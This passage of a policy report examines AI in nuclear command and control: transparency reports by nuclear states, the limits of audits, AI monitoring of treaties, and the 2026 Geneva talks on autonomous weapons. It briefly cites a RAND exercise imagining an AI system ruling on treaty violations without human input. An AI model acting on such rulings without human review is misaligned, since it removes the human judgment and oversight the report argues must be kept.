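Even if nobody can inspect the software, governments can report on how they use it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials of nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and their steps to reduce the risks. Independent audits would check that they follow best practice. The paper also recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. That change would weaken the main military reason for automating steps close to the release of a weapon.

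According to France's report, the five nuclear-weapon states agreed on a common form for their national reports in 2013, so they could add a heading on AI and human control. The United States also held a voluntary event at the 2026 conference to discuss its report. The obstacles are political. *Messages from Moscow* notes that China had submitted no report by April 2026, and that Russia doubts that more transparency reliably reduces risk and refuses to work on risk reduction through the group of five.

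Auditors with full access could find a missing safeguard, but they could not certify that people would keep control under attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. For security reasons, the auditors would also almost certainly be citizens of the country they were auditing, so a rival government would have to trust their word. Audits would therefore help a state find its own mistakes much more than they would reassure its rivals.

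AI might help monitor the parts of an agreement that leave physical traces. Hruby and Miller expect it to find suspicious activity in satellite images and trade data sooner than people would. They cite a RAND working group that imagined an AI system monitoring a treaty and ruling on violations without human input. Such a system might notice a submarine loading unusual torpedoes, but it would be no better than people at inspecting the software inside them.

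Several groups are now trying to turn the general principle into specific measures. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn human launch authority into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project in which the network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab are preparing a menu of options for safer use of AI in nuclear operations. The strict release procedure set out earlier could be one of those options. States could unilaterally adopt separate commands, expiry times and a default of no release, and describe these measures publicly without revealing any codes.

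### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

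The decision settles very little for nuclear weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so the rules may not apply to nuclear weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member could block an attempt to include them. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) had already found that the main efforts to regulate autonomous weapons and military AI did not adequately address the new routes to nuclear escalation.

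Even if the rules covered nuclear weapons, they would probably focus on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. On the public evidence, such rules would not cover Poseidon, Burevestnik or an uncrewed bomber under remote command. They would also still let a crew release fifty missiles with one set of key turns.

Nuclear-armed states have no common definition of human control, according to the Arms Control Association, but the talks could still produce one that they might borrow. Russia will be difficult to satisfy, because in December 2024 it opposed writing "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Requiring one human command per weapon would avoid arguments over "meaningful", because people can count commands. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as a command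 and how close to the release a person has to give it.
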